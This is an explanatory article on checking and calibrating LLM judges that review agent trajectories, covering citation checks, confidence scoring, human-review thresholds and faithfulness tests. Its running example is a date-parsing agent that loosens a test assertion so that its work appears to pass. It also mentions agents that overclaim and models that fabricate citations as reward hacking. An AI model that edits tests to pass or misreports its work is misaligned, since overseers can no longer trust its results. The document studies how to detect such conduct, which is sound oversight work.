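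Developers can also create cases with known answers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, replaces correct citations at three levels of difficulty: with an unrelated case, another case from the same document, or a different page of the same case. For trajectories, a developer could replace a correct citation with a citation to a step from another trajectory, a distant step from the same one, or a similar step, such as the other test run. A person would still have to confirm that the new step doesn't happen to support the claim.

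### Rules that link evidence to verdicts

Once the evidence has labels, a program can check whether the verdict is consistent with them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* uses four rules to do this for a judge that reads up to eight passages and labels whether each supports or refutes a claim. A verdict that breaks any of the rules becomes "not enough information".

- Stance alignment requires at least one passage that the judge itself confidently rated as agreeing with the verdict.
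- Coverage requires the evidence for a "supported" verdict to address everything the claim asserts.
- Conflict declaration requires the verdict "conflicting evidence" when passages point in opposite directions, and forbids it otherwise.
- Attribution review applies to claims about what someone said. A second model call checks whether the passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time.

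The researchers compared the verdicts on 293 claims before and after applying the rules. A change was harmful if it removed a correct verdict, beneficial if it produced one, and neutral if the verdict was wrong both times.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
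| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| All rules | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 220 to 215. The loss came from the 100 real-world claims, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65. Attribution review caused most of the loss, partly because a list of verbs triggered it. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a report of someone's words because it mistook "states" for a verb.

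Stance alignment also caught verdicts that contradicted the judge's own reasoning. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found a passage that refuted this and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. In all five cases of this kind, the judge's ratings of the passages would have given the right verdict.

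Eight of the ten judges that read the same evidence, not just one small model, sometimes gave a verdict that every confident rating contradicted. This happened 27 times, and in 19 of those cases the ratings implied the correct verdict. The program could therefore send such contradictions to a person or ask for a fresh judgement, instead of discarding the information.

The effect of the rules also varied across the ten judges. Without attribution review, the other three rules made 57 harmful changes and 22 beneficial ones. The net effect for each judge ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15. The judge that lost 15 often reported low coverage for verdicts that were right.

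Besides any gain in accuracy, such rules help readers, who can do little with a verdict that no evidence supports. But developers can't simply copy the rules and should measure the effect on their own judge. The correct answer for the date-parsing agent lists "12 passed" as evidence for a pass and the test edit as evidence for a fail. A strict conflict rule would change this correct "fail" to "unclear", although the test edit alone is enough to justify a fail. The coverage rule transfers better. A "pass" should require evidence both that the bug is fixed and that the tests are unchanged.

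### Who checks the checker

Adding a model to check the judge's citations, or another to check the checker, doesn't necessarily improve the result. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a system that requires a second model to agree on what each quotation shows, and 78% of its 166 verdicts were correct. A single judge gave 203 verdicts, of which 75% were correct. A larger judge was right on 30 fewer of the 300 claims than the smaller one, largely because it more often answered that there wasn't enough information.

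A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. Manrique and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The judges in RuVerBench made more varied errors. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories.

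The overlap in RuVerBench suggests that a checker from a different model family could catch many of a judge's errors. Asking the same model again helps less. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes gave most of the benefit, because repeated votes remove random variation but not the mistakes a model makes every time.

The regress also shrinks because each check is narrower than the judge's task. The judge has to assess a whole trajectory, while the support checker only compares one claim with a few steps, and the existence check needs no model. A person can settle most of the remaining questions by reading those few steps.

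The chain can then end with a sample of labels from people. If they label a random set of citations, a developer can estimate how often the checker is wrong in each direction and correct its totals. Let u be the true share of unsupported citations, s the share of these that the checker flags, and f the share of supported citations that it flags by mistake. The total share that it flags is then

q = s·u + f·(1 − u), so u = (q − f) / (s − f)

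Suppose the checker flags 12% of all citations, and in the labelled sample s is 80% and f is 5%. The estimated share of unsupported citations is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong. Any mistakes in the human labels also affect the estimate.

The estimate holds only while the checker's error rates stay the same. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge that looked up citations on the web, and its searches became less reliable during the study. The judge then failed to confirm some real works and tended to call them fabricated, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds. A checker that reads only a stored trajectory doesn't depend on web searches, but its error rates can still shift when a developer changes the model, the prompt or the type of trajectory,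 so each change calls for a new labelled sample.

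## The confidence field and better signals of error

Even after checking the citations, a developer with thousands of verdicts has to decide which ones a person should read. The confidence field is the simplest guide because it contains the judge's estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right, but the structure of the judge's answer can be a better guide.

### What the field asks for

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compares several ways of asking a judge either how confident it is or how likely its answer is to be correct, on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. The question about likelihood is clearer because its answer can be tested. Of 100 verdicts given a likelihood of 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

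A strict schema guarantees that the judge writes a confidence score, but a judge that always writes 0.9 also satisfies it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

*CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence stated before any reasoning estimates whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated after the answer estimates whether that answer is right. The date-parsing schema puts the confidence field last to get the second estimate.

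Confidence in a verdict differs from confidence in a citation. A judge can give a probability near 1 that step 5 shows 12 passing tests but a much lower probability that the agent fixed the bug. A developer who wants both numbers can add a field to each evidence entry for the probability that the step supports the claim. Multiplying the citation probabilities doesn't give the confidence in the verdict, since one reliable citation can justify a "fail", and a "pass" can be wrong because of a step that the judge didn't cite.

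A judge can be confident even when the evidence is mixed. In *Cherry-pick Override*, three judges ruled that the evidence refuted the claim "face masks cause hypoxia", with an average confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included an exception for some patients with lung disease. When the judges wrongly ruled for one side of mixed evidence, their confidence averaged 0.902, compared with 0.933 for correct rulings on one-sided evidence. A confidence threshold high enough to reject most of the wrong rulings would also have rejected many correct ones.

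### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, and people then determine which are right:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the verdicts by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

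ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, and N is the total. For these ten verdicts, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.11.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right verdict at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten terms add up to 2.09, so the score is 0.209. Lower values are better for both measures.

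AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. The judge in the example scores 0.64.

If the judge had written 0.7 every time, its ECE would have been a perfect 0, because seven of the ten verdicts were right. Its Brier score would have been 0.21, almost the same as before. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, since nobody can use a constant confidence to choose which verdicts to review.

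Mohammadi's results include a real example. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged all 100 faultless trajectories and 99% of the faulty ones, so it could not tell them apart. Yet its ECE was 0.148, better than the 0.253 of a larger judge that saw only the request and the reply. Three quarters of the trajectories were faulty, so a judge that flagged nearly everything was right 74% of the time. On a set with few faults, the same confidence values would have been badly miscalibrated.

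### Stated confidence

Frontier models differ widely in how well calibrated their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline.

A better prompt can improve a judge's calibration. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models whether texts were faithful to their sources. The improved prompt included a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both answers before deciding. Calibration error fell for all ten models, for example from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 10.2% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

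Most of the improvement came from the warning. The full prompt lowered older models' accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average but raised newer models' accuracy by 0.7. A warning against overconfidence could make an already cautious judge worse, so developers should test the warning on their own judge.

### Token probabilities and why they saturate

The model's probability for the verdict token is a second source of confidence. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express each verdict and compares the totals. For a "fail", this gives

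confidence = P(fail) / (P(fail) + P(pass))

In the earlier masking example, the model gave "fail" 0.45 and "pass" 0.15, so the confidence is 0.75.

Many commercial models don't provide these numbers. Hsiao reports that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini models stopped with version 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.4 returns them only in some configurations, and *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) notes that its reasoning has to be off.

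Even when the numbers are available, they usually saturate, which means that nearly all of them are close to 1. A judge that reasons first has already reached its decision by the time it writes the verdict field, so the verdict token only copies that decision. In symbols, if x is the trajectory, r the reasoning and v the verdict,

P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(v | x, r)

where the sum covers all the reasoning the judge might have written. Suppose the judge's reasoning would lead to "pass" in 70% of runs and to "fail" in 30%. The overall probability of a pass is then 0.7. But once the judge has written reasoning that ends in a pass, the verdict token has a probability of almost 1. The API reports only this last number, P(v | x, r), which leaves out the uncertainty about the reasoning.

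*Cherry-pick Override* measured the probability of the verdict token in 279 JSON answers that put the reasoning first. The median was 1.000, and the probability never fell below 0.99998. In 57 cases the judge wrongly took one side when the evidence was mixed, and the correct verdict, "conflicting", was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

The effect also occurs outside JSON. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o chose the better of two responses. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation of its verdict probabilities was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

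Reading the probabilities before the judge reasons can be an unreliable workaround. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that judges comparing two responses often don't begin with a verdict. In 924 such cases, the researchers forced a reading from the first token anyway. Swapping the order of the responses changed the result 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge had finished writing. The early reading mostly reflected which response came first. A trajectory judge doesn't compare two responses, but its first token would still come before it had worked through the steps.

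### Agreement across repeated runs

A developer can also run the judge several times and use the share of runs that return the most common verdict as the confidence. This captures variation in reasoning that a single token probability doesn't reflect. But it multiplies the compute needed, and a few runs give only coarse values. With three runs and two possible verdicts, the share can only be 2/3 or 1.

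Strong judges often repeat their verdicts too consistently for agreement between runs to help identify errors. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 agent runs eight times each, and all eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases. Agreement can't separate any wrong verdicts among these cases from the right ones. Older, smaller judges vary more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two of them on closely matched responses, and they departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time.

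A model's answers can be wrong even when nearly all of them agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The study used questions rather than trajectories, and GPT-4.1 is an old model.

Different models can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with JEV, the model that returns only fixed answers and probabilities. The language models repeated JEV's most confident errors 96.0% of the time, versus an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

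### VERDI: confidence from the judge's own checks

VERDI, a method from Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed, looks for signs of error in the analysis the judge has already written, so it needs no further calls to the judge.

First, they replace a single question such as "Are the attributed claims accurate?" with itemised checks in one prompt. The judge lists each claim, looks for evidence, labels the claim as verified, fabricated or not found, and combines the labels into a verdict. On about 476 samples per criterion, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.1% on attribution and from 79.2% to 89.2% on the relevance of skills, but only from 95.8% to 96.0% on overpromising.

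On two other criteria, stricter checks agreed less often with the human labels. For job details, agreement fell from 95.6% to 82.1%. Qi and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to outdated labels and say that a review confirmed 67 of them. But the two drops amount to roughly 105 answers, so outdated labels may not explain the whole decline.

VERDI then calculates three signals. Step-verdict alignment is the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the final verdict:

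SVA = steps aligned with the verdict / steps with a conclusion

Claim-level margin measures how one-sided the claims are:

CLM = claims in the majority direction / all claims

The evidence grounding score (EGS) is the share of quoted text that a program finds in the source, weighted by the length of each quotation. A quotation counts if at least 80% of its tokens match, so one that omits a "not" can still count.

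The program also counts words, hedges such as "however", negations and quotations. A logistic regression, fitted on cases with known answers, combines these four counts with the three signals into a confidence value.

In the good answer about the date-parsing agent, two of the three evidence entries support the verdict "fail". If each entry counts as a step and a claim, SVA and CLM are both 2/3, and EGS is 1 because all the quotations are real. But one test edit is enough for a fail, so the verdict is certain. SVA and CLM therefore understate confidence in a correct "fail" whenever the agent also did some things right. The method's worked example has the same problem. The judge answers "no" because one of three claims is fabricated, and Qi and colleagues count two steps as agreeing with "no", although only one does.

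### How VERDI compares with the other signals

Qi and colleagues tested VERDI on three public datasets: 1,681 news summaries from SummEval, 500 general claims from FEVER and 500 scientific claims from SciFact. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, VERDI's AUROC was 0.717, 0.737 and 0.910. Token probabilities scored 0.371, 0.523 and 0.511, close to chance or worse, and more than 99% of them were above 0.999. The company's own data allowed a comparison with stated confidence:

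| Criterion | Token probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claims attributed to the candidate | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Accuracy of those claims | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Accuracy of job details | 0.706 | Not reported | 0.915 |
| Relevance of skills | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Overpromising | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

VERDI did best where the judge had to compare claims with a document. Stated confidence did best on overpromising, where the judge assesses tone and exaggeration. VERDI did worse than chance on that criterion. Token probabilities did best on the first criterion. Even when token probabilities are all high, they can still rank verdicts, because AUROC depends only on their order.

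The evidence for the individual signals is weaker. On the company's data, the four simple counts alone scored 0.843, slightly better than the 0.832 for all seven features together. The three structural signals alone scored 0.715. On FEVER, the number of negations alone scored 0.718. Qi and colleagues didn't report the evidence grounding score on its own, so we can't tell how much checking the quotations contributed.

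VERDI also misses errors when the judge's reasoning is consistent. In 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict. A judge that passes the date-parsing agent because of steps 2 and 5, without mentioning step 4, would score 1 on all three signals.

For routing, Qi and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini and sent the verdicts with the lowest confidence to people:

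| Criterion | Sent to people | Errors caught | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of attributed claims | 17.6% | 71.1% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy of job details | 22.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% |
| Relevance of skills | 22.2% | 79.3% | 96.8% |

Without routing, the judge's accuracy on these criteria was between 83.0% and 88.3%. Reading about a fifth of the verdicts would therefore have removed most of the errors. Qi and colleagues compared VERDI with stated confidence only on the older GPT-4.1-mini, so the result may differ for newer judges.

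### Averaging across different judges

The largest of these tests on agent trajectories measures severity scores instead of confidence. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated 2,904 coding trajectories from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm). Another model had inserted failures such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. A fixed threshold causes similar problems for severity and confidence scores, although a severity of 9 doesn't mean that the judge is 90% sure.

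Judges used the severity scale differently. In one trajectory, an agent committed a website token that was public by design. The reference severity was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 3 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7, so only GPT-5.5's score would have triggered an alarm set at 7. Opus 4.8 was the best at ranking trajectories, but GPT-5.5's scores were closest to the reference.

Averaging scores from different models worked better than running one model repeatedly, because the biases of different models can partly offset each other. GPT-5.5 alone missed the reference by an average of 0.90 points, compared with 0.85 when its scores were averaged with those of Opus 4.8. Apollo Research chose the best combinations on the same data it used to score them, so the true gain is probably smaller. Combining models from the same company helped less because their errors were similar.

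The reference scores also came from language models, which were told what the inserted failure was. Apollo Research adjusted this process until the scores matched staff intuitions in 99 of 100 cases. A judge could still score well by sharing the biases of the reference models, so the results are better evidence of how judges differ than of how accurate they are.

### Setting a threshold for human review

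If the confidence values are well calibrated, the threshold follows from the costs. Let c be the confidence, L the cost of a wrong verdict and R the cost of a review. Accepting the verdict has an expected cost of (1 − c) · L. Assuming that the reviewer gets it right, a review is worthwhile when

(1 − c) · L > R, so c < 1 − R/L

If a review takes 12 minutes and a wrong verdict wastes two hours of work, people should read every verdict with a confidence below 0.9. A "pass" may need a higher threshold than a "fail", because wrongly passing an agent that cheated can do far more harm than wrongly failing an honest one.

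Since stated confidence is rarely that well calibrated, the developer should use labelled cases to set the threshold. People label a random sample of verdicts, and the developer picks the lowest threshold at which the accepted verdicts meet a target error rate. The developer then tests that threshold on a second labelled sample, because a threshold nearly always looks better on the cases used to pick it. A small sample leaves the error rate quite uncertain. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

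VERDI's threshold maximises the share of errors caught minus the share of correct verdicts flagged. It doesn't account for the consequences of missed errors and false flags, so it suits a first test better than a deployed system.

The labels need checking too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) considers a threshold of 0.9, which would accept 3,744 of JEV's verdicts and send 1,106 to a stronger judge. JEV appeared to make 30 errors on a sample of 240 answers, but only 10 remained after people corrected the labels. A developer who had trusted the original labels would have set the threshold too high.

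Some verdicts should go to a person whatever their confidence. These include "unclear" verdicts, for which the date-parsing schema sets confidence to null, and verdicts that contradict the judge's own evidence.

### Refitting when the judge or the cases change

A confidence value can stop being accurate when the share of faulty trajectories changes, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge flags 90% of faulty trajectories and 10% of faultless ones. If half of all trajectories are faulty, 90% of its flags are right, and a confidence of 0.9 is well calibrated. If 5% are faulty, 32% of its flags are right, and the same 0.9 is far too high.

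*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) measures how well confidence corrections transfer between tasks. One correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each confidence value by a constant T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). This can improve calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the verdicts stay in the same order when ranked by confidence.

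One study tested eight small judges on eight tasks, including maths, coding and summarisation. Platt scaling, which uses two constants where temperature scaling uses one, made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases when fitted on one task and used on another. Temperature scaling made it worse in 9% of cases when fitted on just 16 labelled examples from the new task.

Correcting the confidence values also changes how many verdicts pass a fixed threshold. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on the other tasks and kept the threshold at 0.5, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A developer who refits the confidence values therefore has to choose the threshold again.

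VERDI's regression has the same weakness. Its AUROC was 0.517, barely better than chance, when it was fitted on the company's data and applied to SummEval.

Mohammadi's reply-only judge at first flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, but only 20% to 26% with the same prompt on a newer version of the software that ran the model. New labels are therefore needed after a software update, as they are after a change to the model or the prompt. People should also keep reading a small random sample of the verdicts above the threshold, because otherwise no one would notice if the judge began making confident mistakes.

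## Testing whether the cited evidence determined the verdict

A judge can cite a real step that supports its verdict and still have reached that verdict for another reason, which makes its rationale accurate but unfaithful. A developer can't detect this from the rationale alone, so they have to change the judge's input and check whether the verdict changes too.

### Accurate but unfaithful citations

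A judge might fail any agent that has a failed test run, then find the loosened assertion in step 4 and cite it. The same judge would also fail an honest agent that repaired the parser after its first test run failed.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using retrieved documents. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. The existence and support checks don't test the causal condition.

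### When faithfulness matters

If someone only wants to know whether the date-parsing agent broke the rule, an accurate citation of step 4 is enough, because they can tell from the edit itself, however the judge reached its verdict.

Faithfulness matters when a developer uses the rationales to predict the judge's other verdicts. After reading twenty good rationales that cite changed tests, the developer may expect the judge to pass agents that leave the tests alone. If the judge is actually reacting to failed test runs, it will wrongly flag some of those agents. Unfaithful rationales also make bias hard to find, because a judge might favour long replies or a particular model's style and still cite suitable steps every time. Agents trained on the verdicts learn to satisfy whatever the judge reacts to, which may not be what it cites.

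A rationale can also be faithful when the verdict is wrong. A judge that wrongly passes the date-parsing agent and cites steps 2 and 5 may have relied on exactly those steps.

### Removing and keeping the cited steps

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the passages behind their decisions, define two measures of faithfulness. Let x be the trajectory, r the cited steps and v the original verdict:

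comprehensiveness = P(v | x) − P(v | x without r)

sufficiency = P(v | x) − P(v | r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the verdict becomes much less likely without the cited steps. Sufficiency is best when it is close to zero, which means that the cited steps alone make the verdict about as likely as the whole trajectory does. In this invented example, the judge cites step 4 and always sees the task and the criterion:

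| Steps the judge sees | Probability of "fail" |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.95 |
| All except step 4 | 0.35 |
| Only step 4 | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Both suggest that step 4 determined the verdict.

Passages that match what people mark as evidence can still do badly on these measures. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that read reports of clinical trials. Passages selected using the model's attention weights matched human-marked evidence with a score of 0.506 out of 1, but removing them left the prediction almost unchanged, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002. Another method, based on how small changes to each word affect the output, scored 0.016 for agreement with people and 0.046 for comprehensiveness.

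Many judges don't return usable probabilities, and those of a judge that reasons first are nearly always close to 1. The developer can count changed verdicts instead:

removal flip rate = verdicts that change without the cited steps / verdicts tested

keep-only flip rate = verdicts that change when only the cited steps remain / verdicts tested

If the citations are faithful, the removal flip rate should be high and the keep-only flip rate low. For passes, however, a high keep-only flip rate may reflect caution. A careful judge that sees only steps 2 and 5 can't know whether the agent changed the tests, so it should switch from "pass" to "unclear". The program should record changes to "unclear" separately.

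Claims that a step is missing need a different test, since there is no step to remove. If a judge fails a support agent for issuing a refund without an eligibility check, the developer can insert the check and see whether the verdict changes.

### Comparing with reruns and uncited steps

Some verdicts change even when the trajectory stays the same. *TenetBench* cites an experiment in which identical runs of one judge disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts. Switching hosting services can change more verdicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, gpt-oss-120b was given the same prompt and cases on two services, and its verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims (22%). The developer should therefore run the original and edited trajectories on the same service.

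Removing any step also makes a trajectory shorter and possibly stranger. The developer can measure this effect by removing the same number of uncited steps, of similar type and length. DeYoung and colleagues make a similar comparison with randomly chosen words. On film reviews, their best method for choosing words scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.058 for random words.

Suppose a developer tests 200 "fail" verdicts and gets these invented results:

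| Change to the trajectory | Verdicts that flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited steps | 120 | 60% |
| Remove as many uncited steps | 18 | 9% |
| None (plain rerun) | 8 | 4% |

The cited steps account for about 60 − 9 = 51 percentage points. Reporting only the 60% would overstate their influence.

Removing an uncited step can also show what the judge relied on. If the developer removes step 3 from the date-parsing trajectory, the loosened assertion remains, so a judge that relied on it should still fail the agent, while a judge that reacts to failed test runs would now pass it.

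### Why deletion can mislead

Without step 4, the date-parsing trajectory no longer makes sense, because the tests fail in step 3 and pass in step 5 with no change in between. A judge that relied on step 4 might now pass the agent, answer "unclear" because something seems to be missing, or fail the agent again because the change in test results looks suspicious. If it fails the agent again, it is hard to distinguish from a judge that never relied on step 4.

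Replacing the step avoids this problem. The developer can replace the edit in step 4 with one to the parser that fixes the failing date. The second test run then makes sense, the final reply is true, and the correct verdict is "pass". A judge that still fails the agent must be reacting to something other than the original edit. Developers who already have pairs of faulty and faultless runs can use them for the same test.

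Deletion also misleads when other steps repeat the evidence. If the agent had printed the edited test file in a later step, the judge would still see the loosened assertion after the developer removed step 4. The verdict wouldn't change, even if step 4 had been the reason for it. So the developer has to remove or replace every step that shows the same fact.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this kind of test to systems that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Each system names the conditions its decision depends on. The test changes the case as little as possible so that these conditions no longer hold, has the system decide again, and counts how often the decision changes. The researchers report that systems based on language models gave rationales unfaithful to their own decisions. In the researchers' own system,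 a language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical formulas, and a solver derives the decision. Changing the named conditions within these formulas always changes the decision, but the language model can still mistranslate the requirements or the record.

If a decision stays the same, the stated reasons were a poor guide to what would change it. They may still have been relevant, since a patient may be ineligible for several reasons and the system may have mentioned only some.

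### Citations that follow planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites a document because its words match the answer, rather than because it supplied the evidence. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, answer questions from five retrieved documents. They then copied a short phrase from a cited statement into a different document and asked again. Among the answers that repeated the original statement, 57% cited the altered document if the model had previously considered it relevant but not cited it. The rate was 55% for documents the model had cited for something else and 12% for random documents.

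*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still available.

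They also compared each result with what the model did without the planted words. For documents that the answer hadn't cited, the planted words attracted 9.1% to 14.8% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set of web texts. For documents that the answer had already cited elsewhere, the raw figure was 79% to 90%. But without the planted words it was 100%, because the researchers had selected these documents for being cited. When the researchers counted only citations for the same claim, the planted words had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues made no such comparison, so some of their figures may be too high.

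More charitably, a model that cites the document once the words are in it may just be following the instruction to cite where the answer appears. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened.

These percentages don't apply to trajectory judges. A RAG model may have learned in training who played the Joker, but a judge can't have learned what an agent did in a new run. It can still form an impression from the agent's final reply or the length of the run, then look for evidence afterwards. The planted words also changed only the citation, while a test of a judge has to show what changes the verdict.

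Judges risk citing a step only because its wording matches, since trajectories contain a lot of repetition. For example, the date-parsing agent writes in step 6 that all 12 tests pass, so a judge could cite step 6 for a fact it had read in step 5. A developer could test this by adding "12 passed" to an unrelated observation and checking whether the judge cites that observation instead.

Training a judge to give correct verdicts may not make it more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None was measurably more faithful than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web texts. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. However, the agents worked from fixed documents, and they might behave differently when they search for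 themselves.

### Labels that should not affect the verdict

A developer can also leave the evidence alone and change something irrelevant. Tapwal and colleagues did this by changing the labels on summaries. In most of their experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, but one carried the label of a language model and the other that of an older program. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each judged 1,000 pairs. The table gives the range across the five judges:

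| Method | Chose the "language model" summary, without and with labels | Ties, without and with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Choose, then explain | 460–550, then 750–1,000 | 0, then 0 |
| Reason through fixed criteria | 97–206, then 660–920 | 710–840, then 76–215 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 34–93, then 39–90 | 824–937, then 825–925 |

Of the two mitigations, reasoning through criteria let the judges recognise most pairs as ties, but only when there were no labels. The other, Proof-Before-Preference, locks the judge's notes before the judge scores the summaries, and it kept the verdicts almost unchanged.

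Irrelevant cues also affected the explanations. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 30% to 55% of explanations used wording that matched the cue if the judges only chose a summary and explained their choice. The share was 48% to 70% with fixed criteria and 15% to 26% with Proof-Before-Preference. These figures compare the wording of explanations and don't count invented facts, so they are better evidence of rationalisation than of fabrication.

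When the researchers swapped the labels, the judges that chose first and explained afterwards still picked the same summary 750 to 1,000 times. If these judges had preferred the label "language model", they should have switched to the other summary. The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but it isn't clear how.

Some of Proof-Before-Preference's stability also comes from its many ties, since a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly stable. Ties were usually right here, as two people who compared 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But the summaries were too similar to show whether the method still detects real differences. The study also reports no confidence intervals.

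### Ruling against the listed evidence

*Cherry-pick Override* tests whether a judge's verdict agrees with its own list of evidence. It used 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels "conflicting". Each judge received the evidence and listed what supported or refuted the claim. It then gave a verdict with the list in its context, and could choose "conflicting".

| Judge | One-sided rulings | Rulings against evidence it had listed |
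|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 (35%) |

When a judge overrode evidence, it had usually listed two opposing items. In a separate test, the judges ruled without listing evidence, then were asked in a new conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways and had to quote a passage for each side. In cases where the evidence conflicted but the judge had ruled for one side, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence didn't conflict and they had ruled correctly for one side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The test wasn't reliable enough for the other two judges.

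So a judge can find the opposing evidence and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. The verdict may still be faithful, because the judge may have considered the opposing items and found them weak. The dataset's labels are also uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, there were none that both considered conflicting. To test whether the opposing items influenced the verdict, a developer would have to remove them and run the judge again, which this experiment didn't do.

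Making the list did help somewhat, as three of the four judges gave fewer one-sided rulings than they did without it. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer, but it also wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. gpt-oss-120b gave 14 fewer without making more of these mistakes.

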